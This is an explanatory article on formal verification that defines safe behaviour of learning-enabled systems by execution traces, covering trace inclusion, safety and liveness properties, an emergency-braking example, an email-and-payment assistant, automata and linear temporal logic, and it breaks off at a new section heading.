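# Defining safe and unsafe behaviour of learning-enabled systems by their execution traces

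## Systems, executions and sets of traces

Computer scientists often describe a system by the ways it can run. A trace is the sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through in one run, or the sequence of events that occur during it. A requirement is then a set of permitted traces, and a system is safe in this sense if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. People disagree about what "safe" should cover, and under this definition whoever specifies the set decides.

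The idea of defining safe behaviour by execution traces comes from work on concurrent programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers now apply it to learning-enabled systems, in which at least one component learns its behaviour from training data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Such systems increasingly support critical work in medicine, finance, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation.

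### Traces and inclusion

A state is a snapshot of whatever the description tracks, such as a car's position and speed. An event is something that happens at a step, such as sending an email. The modeller chooses what to include in a state, and this limits which requirements can be expressed. For example, a speed limit cannot be expressed in a model that records position but not speed.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states, $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$. If the program terminates, the sequence repeats the final state for ever. The convention looks odd, but it spares everyone a separate set of rules for runs that end. A property is then a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all of its own sequences lie in the set. Katoen, in *Model Checking*, a university lecture course, writes the condition as an inclusion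 between two sets. With the environment written in as well, it reads:

$$S \text{ satisfies } P \text{ in } E \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{Traces}(S,E) \subseteq P$$

Here $S$ is the system and $E$ is the environment model, which describes how the surroundings can behave. $\mathrm{Traces}(S,E)$ is the set of all traces the two can produce together, called the trace semantics of $S$ in $E$. The set $P$ is a trace property.

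A single trace outside $P$ breaks the inclusion. Probability plays no part, so a trace that occurs once in a billion drives counts as much as one that occurs every day. Whether a trace belongs to $P$ depends on that trace alone, not on what the system does in its other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2008) make this point central in *Hyperproperties*. They deduce from the definition that removing traces from a system that satisfies a trace property can never make it violate that property.

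### An emergency brake with a camera

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied an automatic emergency braking system. A camera sends pictures to a neural network, which predicts whether there is an obstacle ahead. A controller combines that prediction with the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and brakes if necessary. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next picture, so the system forms a loop. A typical requirement is that the car always stays more than five metres from the obstacle.

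Four states are enough for a toy version: *far*, *near*, *stopped* and *collided*. Suppose that the obstacle stands still on a dry road and that the car always moves from *far* to *near* in one step. In *near* the controller brakes if the network reports an obstacle, and the brakes are good enough to stop the car in time. After stopping or colliding, the car stays where it is. If the network recognises the obstacle in every picture that can arise in *near*, the system has exactly one trace:

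$$\textit{far},\ \textit{near},\ \textit{stopped},\ \textit{stopped},\ \ldots$$

Let $P$ be the set of all infinite sequences of these four states in which *collided* never appears. The trace above is in $P$, so the inclusion holds and the system is safe.

Now suppose that the environment can present one picture, say the obstacle against a low sun, for which the network reports an empty road. The controller does not brake. The set of possible traces gains a second member:

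$$\textit{far},\ \textit{near},\ \textit{collided},\ \textit{collided},\ \ldots$$

This trace is outside $P$, so the inclusion fails. It fails however seldom the sun is that low.

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on a test set. Dreossi and colleagues give the standard formula, which adds the false positives to the false negatives and divides by the number of test pictures, so every picture has the same weight. This measure can rank networks in the opposite order to the trace definition. Suppose two networks are tested on 10,000 pictures. Network A makes 300 errors, a rate of 3%, all on distant obstacles, and never errs on a picture that can arise in *near*. The controller would not have braked in *far* anyway, so the only trace is still the safe one. Network B makes one error, a rate of 0.01%, but that error is on the low-sun picture in *near* and makes the car unsafe.

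"Not all misclassifications are equally important", as Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, put it. Dreossi and colleagues found a way to locate the important ones. They simulate the car once with a perfect classifier and once with a classifier that is always wrong. Some starting speeds and distances lead to a violation only in the second simulation, and it is there that they look for errors of the real network that matter. (A network that errs only at the worst moments could in principle do more damage than one that is always wrong, so the comparison tells them where to look and proves nothing about the rest.)

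They also tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 generated road pictures that varied in brightness and in the sideways position and distance of a car. Inception-v3 did better overall, but it missed the car in one picture among others it classified correctly. The coordinates put that car almost at the closest distance on the scale. Both networks are old, but an average would hide an error like this for a newer network too.

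A single missed frame does not always cause a collision, because a real camera takes another picture a moment later and the car may still have room to stop. In the toy version, the network receives only one frame. In a more detailed model, the trace would include the later frames and the braking that follows them, so it would show whether the miss led to a collision.

Testers also cannot avoid the problem by trying every picture, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ different values, a number with more than four million digits.

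### An assistant that sends email and moves money

Traces of events suit software agents better than traces of positions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Each event in its trace carries data: who receives the message or the money, what the message contains, how much the assistant transfers. The assistant has to follow three rules:

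- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a cap $c$ in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Each rule is a set of traces. The revocation rule, for instance, is

$$P_{\text{revoke}} = \{\, t : \text{there are no } i < j \text{ such that } t_i \text{ is a revocation and } t_j \text{ sends something} \,\}$$

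where $t_i$ is the event at position $i$. It has the same shape as an older security rule in Clarkson and Schneider, under which a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. The assistant must obey all three rules, so its permitted set is the intersection of the three sets.

The cap shows why we must judge the whole trace. If $c$ is 500 euros, a transfer of 300 euros to Ana is allowed and so is one of 250, but making both on the same day breaks the rule. A reviewer who checked each transfer separately would approve both, unless something kept a running total. The revocation rule also depends on history, because the same email is permitted at ten o'clock and forbidden at eleven if the user revoked access in between.

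Applying the rule on personal data requires less history but more judgement. A program can add up transfers and can tell whether a revocation has occurred. Whether the body of an email contains personal data depends on what the text means, and Ray assumes that only a fallible judge can decide this. The set of permitted traces is therefore defined only as precisely as the phrase "personal data".

The assistant's environment consists of the user, the people who write to it, and the documents and messages it reads. Text from outsiders can influence what the assistant proposes to do. $\mathrm{Traces}(S,E)$ therefore has to include runs in which an outsider sends a message asking the assistant to forward a payslip to a stranger, unless there is good reason to exclude such messages from $E$.

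### What learning changes

None of the definitions so far refers to learning. For an ordinary program, though, people can inspect $S$, because the source code or circuit description specifies what happens at each step. Verification of such systems has made considerable progress. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its formal specification, which gives strong protection against crashes and unsafe operations.

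A neural network is also code that anyone with access can read, but it consists of a long series of multiplications by learned numbers, the weights, and no part of it is an instruction such as "brake for pedestrians". In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) thought that modelling a network with thousands of parameters was already hard, even with training frozen, and current language models have billions of parameters.

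Learning theory also offers guarantees, usually that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned component has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* objects that most of these bounds make the somewhat unrealistic assumption that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The trace definition raises a further difficulty, because even a valid bound limits only an average. Network B would satisfy a strict bound despite its single error in *near*.

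It is also hard to say what the learned component should do. Nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a human being. Seshia and colleagues concluded that formal specifications of such components may be unnecessary, and that people should specify the end-to-end behaviour of the system instead. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is fairly easy to make precise and does not refer to the network. This is probably the best argument for using traces here, since the requirement concerns distances and collisions, which people can define, rather than the content of pictures.

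The drawback is that someone has to model the environment, because a network's errors lead to collisions only through roads, brakes and other drivers. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the verification task as $E, M \models P$, where $E$ is the environment, $M$ is the system, $P$ is the property to verify, and $\models$ means "satisfies". It explains that specifying $E$ makes assumptions explicit. In the braking example, whether the system is safe depends on these assumptions, even when the car stays the same. With ice on the road, the car can slide from *near* to *collided* even if its network is perfect, and network B becomes safe if $E$ excludes the low sun.

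Verifiers have traditionally coped with unknown surroundings by making the model too generous, so that it allows everything the real environment can do and some things it cannot. This works because of how inclusion behaves:

$$\mathrm{Traces}(S, E_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \mathrm{Traces}(S, E_{\text{model}}) \subseteq P$$

If a model contains every trace the real car can produce, proving that all the model's traces are safe also proves that the car's are. But if the model leaves out some real behaviour, the car may produce traces that the model doesn't contain, and the proof then no longer covers the car.

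Seshia and colleagues doubt that the generous approach will carry over to a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone all the ways they can change. And a model that lets the other drivers do anything at all will contain collisions that no car could avoid, so the verifier would report far too many spurious bugs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a common response, which is to state the assumptions about the environment explicitly, as one side of a contract. The guarantee then holds as long as those assumptions do, but nobody can enforce them on a public road.

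Some systems also go on learning after deployment. Suppose the car sets off again after each stop, and its network keeps adjusting its weights to the pictures it meets. Knowing that the car is in *near* and which picture the camera sees is no longer enough to predict the next step: the same picture may lead to a stop on Monday and a collision on Friday. The weights therefore belong to the state. If $w_i$ stands for the weights at step $i$, a trace now looks like this:

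$$(\textit{far}, w_0),\ (\textit{near}, w_1),\ (\textit{stopped}, w_2),\ (\textit{far}, w_3),\ \ldots$$

The environment now supplies the inputs, which also change later versions of the network. To show that $\mathrm{Traces}(S,E)$ lies in $P$, a verifier has to cover every set of weights that some sequence of pictures from $E$ could produce. Checking Monday's weights does not establish how the network will behave with Friday's. Seshia and colleagues say a verifier can either account for the future changes in advance or verify the system again, step by step, as it changes. The same reasoning applies to an assistant whose weights stay fixed but which keeps notes between sessions, because the notes affect what it does and so belong to its state.

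### Why funders asked for precise specifications

In February 2023 NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

Network B illustrates the weakness that motivated the NSF call. Developers evaluate machine-learning systems point by point on a fixed test set, and NSF considered that this gives only limited assurance once a system meets unprecedented conditions. Applicants had to state in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for their system ($P$ in the notation above) and identify the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold ($E$). The call also excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of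 better accuracy on standard tasks.

NSF announced a first round of $10.9 million for eleven projects. One of them, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, comes very close to the trace definition. Its abstract describes system-level safety as depending on whether the behaviours that arise when learning components interact with the physical world satisfy the safety requirements.

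The programme did not require proof that every trace is safe. According to its call, verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". The programme accepted guarantees based on systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic environments. The evidence could come from analysis backed by experiment, from mathematical proof, or from both. Applicants still had to state precisely what they were guaranteeing.

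That demand is easier to meet for some systems than for others. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's researchers and others in the field, notes that most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods and work on systems that combine computers with physical machinery. In those fields, a requirement like "the quadrotor does not hit the ceiling" is already nearly a set of traces. The report finds safety no less important for chatbots and for tools that recommend treatments to doctors, but less well defined.

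## What makes a set of traces a safety property

Any set of traces can serve as a requirement, but computer scientists call it a safety property only if every violation happens at a definite point in the trace and nothing afterwards can undo it. The rule that a car must never hit an obstacle is a safety property, because a collision breaks it whatever the car does next. If an assistant must eventually answer the user but has no deadline, the requirement is not a safety property, because however long the user has waited, the answer might still arrive at the next step. The term describes how a requirement can fail and is only loosely connected with harm.

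### From an informal distinction to a definition

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He was looking for a practical way to prove the correctness of programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible. Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. But multiprocess algorithms, Lamport later recalled, seldom have a point at which they should stop, so he needed more general properties.

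One of Lamport's examples has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and a consumer, which takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. The two must also keep sending and receiving messages forever, which is a liveness property. To prove this, Lamport had to exclude executions in which one process stops forever. He could leave them in when proving safety, since a stopped process puts nothing into a full buffer.

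In a later note on his 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport wrote that he "stole" the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, where they mean something else. The paper contains no general definition of either class in terms of traces, nor the phrase "bad thing", which people now use to explain safety. Lamport formalised safety in 1984. A year later, Alpern and Schneider published a slightly different definition of safety and the first formal definition of liveness.

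Write $\Sigma$ for the set of all possible states (or events), $\Sigma^*$ for the finite sequences of them and $\Sigma^\omega$ for the infinite ones. Write $t_{<i}$ for the first $i$ elements of a trace $t$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall t \in \Sigma^\omega:\quad t \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall u \in \Sigma^\omega:\;\; t_{<i}\,u \notin P$$

A set of traces $P$ is a safety property if every trace that violates $P$ begins with a finite sequence of steps whose every continuation also violates $P$. Such a sequence is called a bad prefix.

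A liveness property has no bad prefixes at all:

$$\forall a \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists u \in \Sigma^\omega:\;\; a\,u \in P$$

Any beginning $a$ of a run can be extended by some continuation $u$ so that the whole run satisfies the requirement, and $u$ may depend on $a$. Alpern and Schneider considered and rejected a stricter definition, in which the same continuation must work after every beginning. Suppose notifications must eventually stay on for good if the user asked for them at the start, and must otherwise eventually stay off for good. Any finite run has a correct continuation, but no single continuation works both for users who asked for notifications and for users who didn't.

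Both formulas range over every continuation, including ones that the system could never produce. When the sun is low, network B from the braking example classifies the road as empty, so a collision is certain. Yet *far*, *near* is not a bad prefix, because the trace that continues with *stopped* is in the permitted set. The shortest bad prefix is *far*, *near*, *collided*, so a program that waits for a bad prefix will report this collision only once it has happened.

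Alpern and Schneider pointed out that nobody can prove these definitions are the right ones, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not precise notions. But they argued that the definition of liveness could not be looser. If a supposed liveness property ruled out some finite beginning of a trace, that beginning would be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property.

### Collisions, revocations, answers and deadlines

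The collision rule is the easiest case. Any trace that violates it reaches *collided* after finitely many steps, and the sequence up to that point is a bad prefix. The rule is also an invariant of a safe car because it is a condition on single states that holds in every reachable state, so one could check it one state at a time, in any order.

The revocation rule is also a safety property, and its shortest bad prefix ends with the first thing the assistant sends after the user revokes access. But it is not an invariant over the original events, because it depends on their order. A run with the email before the revocation contains the same events as a run with the email after it, so a test that looks at each event separately must pass both or fail both. Wayne's *safety and liveness* gives more examples. A traffic light that must not go straight from green to red needs a rule about pairs of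 states, and two states twenty steps apart can break the rule that each client receives a message at most once.

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. For example, a variable *revoked* can start as false and become true when the user revokes access. The rule then becomes "the assistant sends nothing while *revoked* is true", which is an invariant over the enlarged states. This works for every safety property if the state stores the whole history, because the invariant can then be "the history so far is not a bad prefix". The conversion is useful because the standard way to prove a safety property is to find a suitable invariant.

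Lamport ran into the same problem in 1977 with an algorithm in which processes take numbers and wait their turn. He wanted to prove that it was "first come, first served", but that property is about the order of events, so he could not state it directly as an invariant. He could have added variables to record clock readings, but instead he altered the program so that the earlier process could never finish its turn, and proved that the later one could then never begin. In his note on the paper, he prefers proofs without history variables because what a program does next depends on its current state, not its past. He accepts that they may be necessary when the requirement itself is about history. The revocation rule is such a requirement, and in practice either the assistant or the mail server must record the revocation for either to act on it.

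"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property. Any finite run, even one with 10,000 requests outstanding, can be continued by answering those requests one after another with no new ones arriving. The continued run satisfies the requirement, so the finite run was not a bad prefix. According to lecture slides from Saarland University, a system violates a liveness property only in "infinite time". "The network misclassifies only finitely many pictures" is also a liveness property. A million errors in a row do not refute it, since the network might classify every later picture correctly.

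Suppose the brakes must engage within 0.5 seconds of an alarm, and each state records the time. A car that breaks this rule reaches a state more than 0.5 seconds after the alarm in which its brakes have still not engaged. The run up to that state is a bad prefix, so adding the deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. This works only if the deadline is a specific number. "There is some time limit within which the brakes always respond" is still a liveness property, because after any finite delay the limit might be longer.

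The deadline rule is a safety property if we consider only traces in which time goes on without limit. But the definition also covers traces in which the clock advances by a quarter of a second, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so never gets past the deadline. If the brakes never engage in such a trace, it violates the rule but has no bad prefix. Real clocks do not behave like this, and *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) handles the problem by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

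Engineers usually want the deadline anyway. Lamport wrote in 1977 that, for real programs, proving that something must eventually happen is not enough, because people want it to happen within a reasonable time. He sketched how to include time limits in a liveness proof, but was unsure whether such a simple approach could handle the complexities of a real implementation.

### Every requirement is safety and liveness combined

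Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "no transfer before approval, and approval eventually comes", which joins a safety property and a liveness property with "and". A run with an unapproved transfer has a bad prefix, so the requirement is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because a run with no approvals and no transfers violates it without having a bad prefix.

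Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property splits in this way. Given a property $P$, let $\overline{P}$ be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for $P$. Every trace in $P$ belongs to $\overline{P}$, because each of its prefixes can be extended to a trace in $P$, namely the trace itself. The set $\overline{P}$ is also a safety property, because any trace outside it has a bad prefix for $P$, and every other trace with that prefix is outside it too. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (2016 online version) describes $\overline{P}$ as the strongest safety property that $P$ implies.

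For the liveness part, take $P$ and add every trace that does have a bad prefix:

$$L = P \,\cup\, (\Sigma^\omega \setminus \overline{P})$$

To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite beginning $a$. If $a$ is not a bad prefix for $P$, some continuation of it lies in $P$ and therefore in $L$. If $a$ is a bad prefix, all its continuations lie outside $\overline{P}$ and therefore in $L$. Either way $a$ has a continuation in $L$. It remains to intersect the two sets:

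$$\overline{P} \cap L \;=\; (\overline{P} \cap P) \,\cup\, \big(\overline{P} \cap (\Sigma^\omega \setminus \overline{P})\big) \;=\; P \cup \emptyset \;=\; P$$

*A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives essentially this calculation and shows that it also applies to requirements on branching trees of possible futures.

In the approval example, $\overline{P}$ is "no transfer without an earlier approval", and $L$ is "approval eventually comes, or a transfer happens without an earlier approval". This $L$ is a slightly odd requirement. Most people would write "approval eventually comes" instead, which also works, so the split is not unique.

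Alpern and Schneider's proof uses topology, the mathematics of closeness, following a suggestion by Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. A set is closed if it contains every trace that its members come arbitrarily close to, and the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. For example, runs in which approval comes at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on get closer and closer to the run in which approval never comes. They all satisfy "approval eventually comes", but the run they approach does not, so the set of traces that satisfy this property is not closed. A set is dense if its members come arbitrarily close to every trace. The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because any finite beginning can still be continued into a member of the set.

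The same paper also proves that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states, which makes the theorem less impressive. For example, the collision rule is the intersection of "the car never collides, or it ends up in *stopped* for ever" and "the car never collides, or it ends up in *far* for ever". (The definitions allow sequences in which a car recovers from a collision, even though no real car would produce them.) A trace cannot end up in two different states for ever, so a trace that satisfies both properties never collides. No finite run is enough to violate either property, although a single crash violates the collision rule. Splitting a requirement is therefore useful only if the parts are easier to deal with.

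Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, showed that safety and liveness properties call for different proofs. They studied properties that can be described by a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the machine keeps returning to certain marked states. When the automaton is deterministic, an invariance argument is enough to prove a safety property. A proof of liveness also needs a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease for ever, such as the number of people ahead in a queue. They also gave a procedure that builds a property's safety part and liveness part from its automaton. Applied to "the program stops with the right answer", it returns "the program never stops with a wrong answer" and "the program stops", the same pair that Floyd had treated.

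### Safety properties and harm

Suppose a medical pump is required only to deliver each prescribed dose eventually. If it never delivers the drug, the patient may die, but the pump has not violated a safety property at any point, because the dose could still come. If each dose must instead arrive within ten minutes, the same idle pump violates a safety property as soon as the ten minutes are over, even though the danger to the patient is the same under both requirements.

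Conversely, a safety property need not rule out anything harmful. Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point, so "the value of $x$ differs in any two successive states" is a safety property even if no one is harmed when $x$ stays the same.

A system that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. An assistant that never acts leaks no personal data, never exceeds its transfer cap and sends nothing after a revocation. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) explains why, for properties that are unaffected when a state repeats. It treats a halted system as one that repeats its last state forever. A trace then satisfies a safety property exactly when the property would also hold no matter where along the trace the system halted. Halting therefore cannot violate such a property unless the run has already violated it.

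The blog post *A liveness example in TLA+* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) specifies a lift's movements in TLA+, a specification language that Lamport designed. The specification initially allowed the lift to set off upwards, stop between two floors and stay there for ever. It needed a liveness requirement to exclude this behaviour. A crash does not violate any invariant that held before it, because a crashed system never enters another state. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* has a similar example, in which a program that manages servers passes every invariant but fails its first liveness check by crashing.

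Halting in Lamport's sense means that everything in the recorded state stays the same, which is often impossible for physical systems. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when its software stops working, its position keeps changing, and its state may go from *near* to *collided*. Clocks also keep running, which is why the idle pump violates a deadline.

Designers therefore combine safety rules with liveness requirements or deadlines, so that the system also does its job. The combination can have bad prefixes that its parts do not have. Suppose that the assistant must send nothing after a revocation and must eventually answer every request by email. If a user makes a request and revokes access a moment later, the assistant can still satisfy either requirement but not both, because it would have to send the answer after the revocation. The request and revocation form a bad prefix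 for the combined requirement, even though the assistant has done nothing wrong and may have had no time to answer before the revocation.

Lamport calls a safety property and a liveness property machine closed if this cannot happen, that is, if every finite run that satisfies the safety property has a continuation that satisfies both. He recommends that system specifications be machine closed, because otherwise a reader cannot tell which steps are allowed from the rules for single steps alone. The assistant's specification would be machine closed if it required an answer to every request unless the user revokes access first.

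### What a finite record can settle

The classification, as Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023), in *Quantitative safety and liveness*, describe it, is about whether someone can falsify a property by observing a finite part of an infinite trace. With a safety property, a tester who finds a violation can hand over a finite recording, and another person can replay it and check the claim without having to know what the system did next. No such recording exists for a liveness property. Confirmation is a separate matter, and here the two classes do not line up so neatly:

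| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car never collides | Yes | No |
| The brakes engage within 0.5 seconds of every alarm | Yes | No |
| No transfer before approval | Yes | Yes, once approval has come |
| Approval eventually comes | No | Yes, once it has come |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |

The rule against unapproved transfers is unusual among safety properties because the assistant can no longer break it after the approval. A car can break a rule against collisions for as long as it drives. A recording of a million kilometres without a collision is the beginning of some traces that stay safe for ever and of others that end in a crash on the next bend, so the recording alone proves nothing about later steps. For example, a car with network B could drive for years before it met the obstacle against a low sun.

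When people trust a car more after a million uneventful kilometres, often rightly, they are relying on something besides the recording, such as knowledge of how the car works or the assumption that future roads will resemble past ones. A recording can refute a claim of safety only if someone can see from it that the bad thing occurred. This is easy for a collision and harder for a breach of the rule on personal data.

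### When every trace ends

An assistant's session usually ends, and its trace is infinite only by the convention that the final state repeats forever. Lamport shows in *Safety versus Liveness* that, under this convention, a finished run satisfies "the door is closed infinitely often" exactly when the door is closed in its last state. If the trace records events instead of states, and the last event is a transfer of 300 euros, repeating it forever would break any cap on the total transferred. It is better to add an event *end* and repeat that.

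If every session is certain to end, and the trace records when it does, the distinction between safety and liveness largely disappears. For example, the requirement "the assistant answers every request before the session ends" is not yet violated if a request is unanswered at step 50. But once *end* appears in the trace with the request still open, the only possible continuation is an endless sequence of *end* events, so the request can never be answered and the finished session is a bad prefix. The same argument works for any requirement, so every trace property is a safety property relative to the condition that every session ends. Henzinger's treatment of clocks follows the same pattern, with the progress of time as the condition.

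While the session is still running, a transfer over the cap shows up in the trace at the step where it happens, but a missing answer may not count as a violation until the session is over, when the assistant can no longer send it. If the designers know that no session lasts longer than 100 steps, "eventually" already means "within 100 steps", and they may prefer to set an earlier deadline.

Checking finished logs also requires knowing that they are finished. A log may stop because the session ended or because the recording failed, and without an *end* event the two cases can look identical. A transfer over the cap is a violation in either case, but an unanswered request is not a violation if the recording failed, since the assistant may have answered it after the recording stopped.

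## Languages for describing safe traces

A set of permitted traces is usually infinite, so it can't be listed in full. People instead describe it with a finite text, such as a formula or a table, and the semantics of the language determine which traces satisfy that description. Some languages can express only the order of events, while others also cover distances, deadlines or sums of money. Checking tends to get harder as the language becomes more expressive.

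No language can describe every set of traces. Each text is a finite string of symbols, so all the texts of a language fit into one numbered list. The sets of infinite traces don't fit into any such list, even with only two kinds of event, so most of them have no description. This does little harm, because people have to be able to state a requirement before they can ask for it.

Regular expressions are one way to write such a text. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, uses a version for infinite traces. Take the rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access, and write $s$ for sending, $r$ for revoking and $o$ for any other event. The permitted set is

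$$(s+o)^\omega \;+\; (s+o)^*\, r\, (r+o)^\omega$$

where $+$ means "or", $*$ means "repeated any finite number of times, perhaps none" and $\omega$ means "repeated for ever". The first part covers traces in which the user never revokes access. In the second part, the user revokes access at some point and no sending follows.

### An automaton with three states

A finite automaton describes the same set as a small machine. It reads the trace one event at a time, and a table determines how each event changes its state. The revocation rule needs three states, and the automaton starts in *active*:

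| Current state | After *send* | After *revoke* | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *active* | *active* | *revoked* | *active* |
| *revoked* | *violated* | *revoked* | *revoked* |
| *violated* | *violated* | *violated* | *violated* |

On the trace *send, revoke, send*, the automaton stays in *active* on the first event, moves to *revoked* on the second, and rejects the trace on the third by moving to *violated*. No event leads out of *violated*, because every continuation of a bad prefix also breaks the rule. An infinite trace is permitted exactly when the automaton never enters *violated*.

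*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic finite automaton in the usual way, as a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, an initial state, a function that gives the next state, and a set of accepting states. If *active* and *revoked* are the accepting states, the automaton above accepts the finite traces that have not broken the rule. If *violated* is the only accepting state, it accepts the bad prefixes. Much of the literature uses the second convention, so an accepted trace may be one that has broken the rule.

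The automaton's current state is its only record of the past. For the revocation rule, it serves the same purpose as the variable *revoked* added in the previous section. Watanabe and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. The automaton's state must record which of the two the robot has already visited. If the robot observes nothing, then the shipwreck, then nothing, then the fish, the automaton changes state at the second and fourth steps and ends in an accepting state.

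### Linear temporal logic

Tables become awkward when there are many rules. Combining three rules with three states each into one automaton can take 27 states, whereas three formulas can simply be joined with "and".

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic as a way to reason about programs. Like Lamport, Pnueli was interested in programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems, which are judged by whether they respond correctly to each request. This requirement can be written with explicit time variables: for every time $t_1$ at which a request arrives, there is a later time $t_2$ at which the system grants it. Pnueli considered that approach more powerful than necessary, so he chose a weaker language, adapted from a logic of tenses that philosophers had studied. He concentrated on properties that hold throughout a run and on events that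 must eventually follow others.

The modern version is called linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas contain predicates such as *send*, which are true or false at each position of a trace, and the usual "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$). Four operators refer to time:

- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next position.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later position.
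- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later position.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every position before that.

Two of them are enough to define the rest. If $t,i \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at position $i$ of trace $t$, then

$$t,i \models \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad t,i{+}1 \models \varphi$$

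$$t,i \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \quad\text{iff}\quad \exists k \ge i:\; t,k \models \psi \;\text{ and }\; t,j \models \varphi \text{ for all } i \le j < k$$

"Eventually $\varphi$" is then $\textit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" is $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position.

The revocation rule becomes

$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{revoke} \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send})$$

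The formula is easiest to read from the inside. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send}$ is true at a position if the assistant sends nothing from there on, and the $\mathsf{X}$ moves the starting point one step later. In any trace that begins *send, revoke, send*, nothing may be sent after the revocation, but the third event is a send. The implication is therefore false at the second position, and the whole formula is false however the trace continues.

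"Every request is eventually answered" is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{request} \Rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{answer})$. The mixed requirement from the previous section, "no transfer before approval, and approval eventually comes", is simply $\neg\textit{transfer}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{approve}$. To require only the first half, one adds "or no transfer ever happens":

$$(\neg\textit{transfer}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{approve}) \;\vee\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{transfer}$$

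The syntax of a formula is sometimes enough to show that it is a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, cite a result by Sistla: a formula is safe if "not" appears only directly in front of predicates and the only temporal operators are $\mathsf{G}$ and $\mathsf{X}$. Writing $\textit{revoke} \Rightarrow \ldots$ as $\neg\textit{revoke} \vee \ldots$ puts the revocation rule into this form. The test misses some safety properties, such as the approval formula, which is safe but contains $\mathsf{U}$. For LTL in general, deciding whether a formula is safe is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the formula's length, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

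A safety rule can also refer to earlier events. With an operator $\mathsf{O}$ for "at some earlier position", the revocation rule is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{send} \Rightarrow \neg\mathsf{O}\,\textit{revoke})$, which means that whenever the assistant sends something, no revocation has come before. According to Kupferman and Vardi, the safety properties in LTL are exactly those that can be written as $\mathsf{G}$ followed by a formula about the past. This form suits a program that monitors events as they arrive, because the program can determine at each event whether the condition holds at that point.

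### Formulas for traces that end

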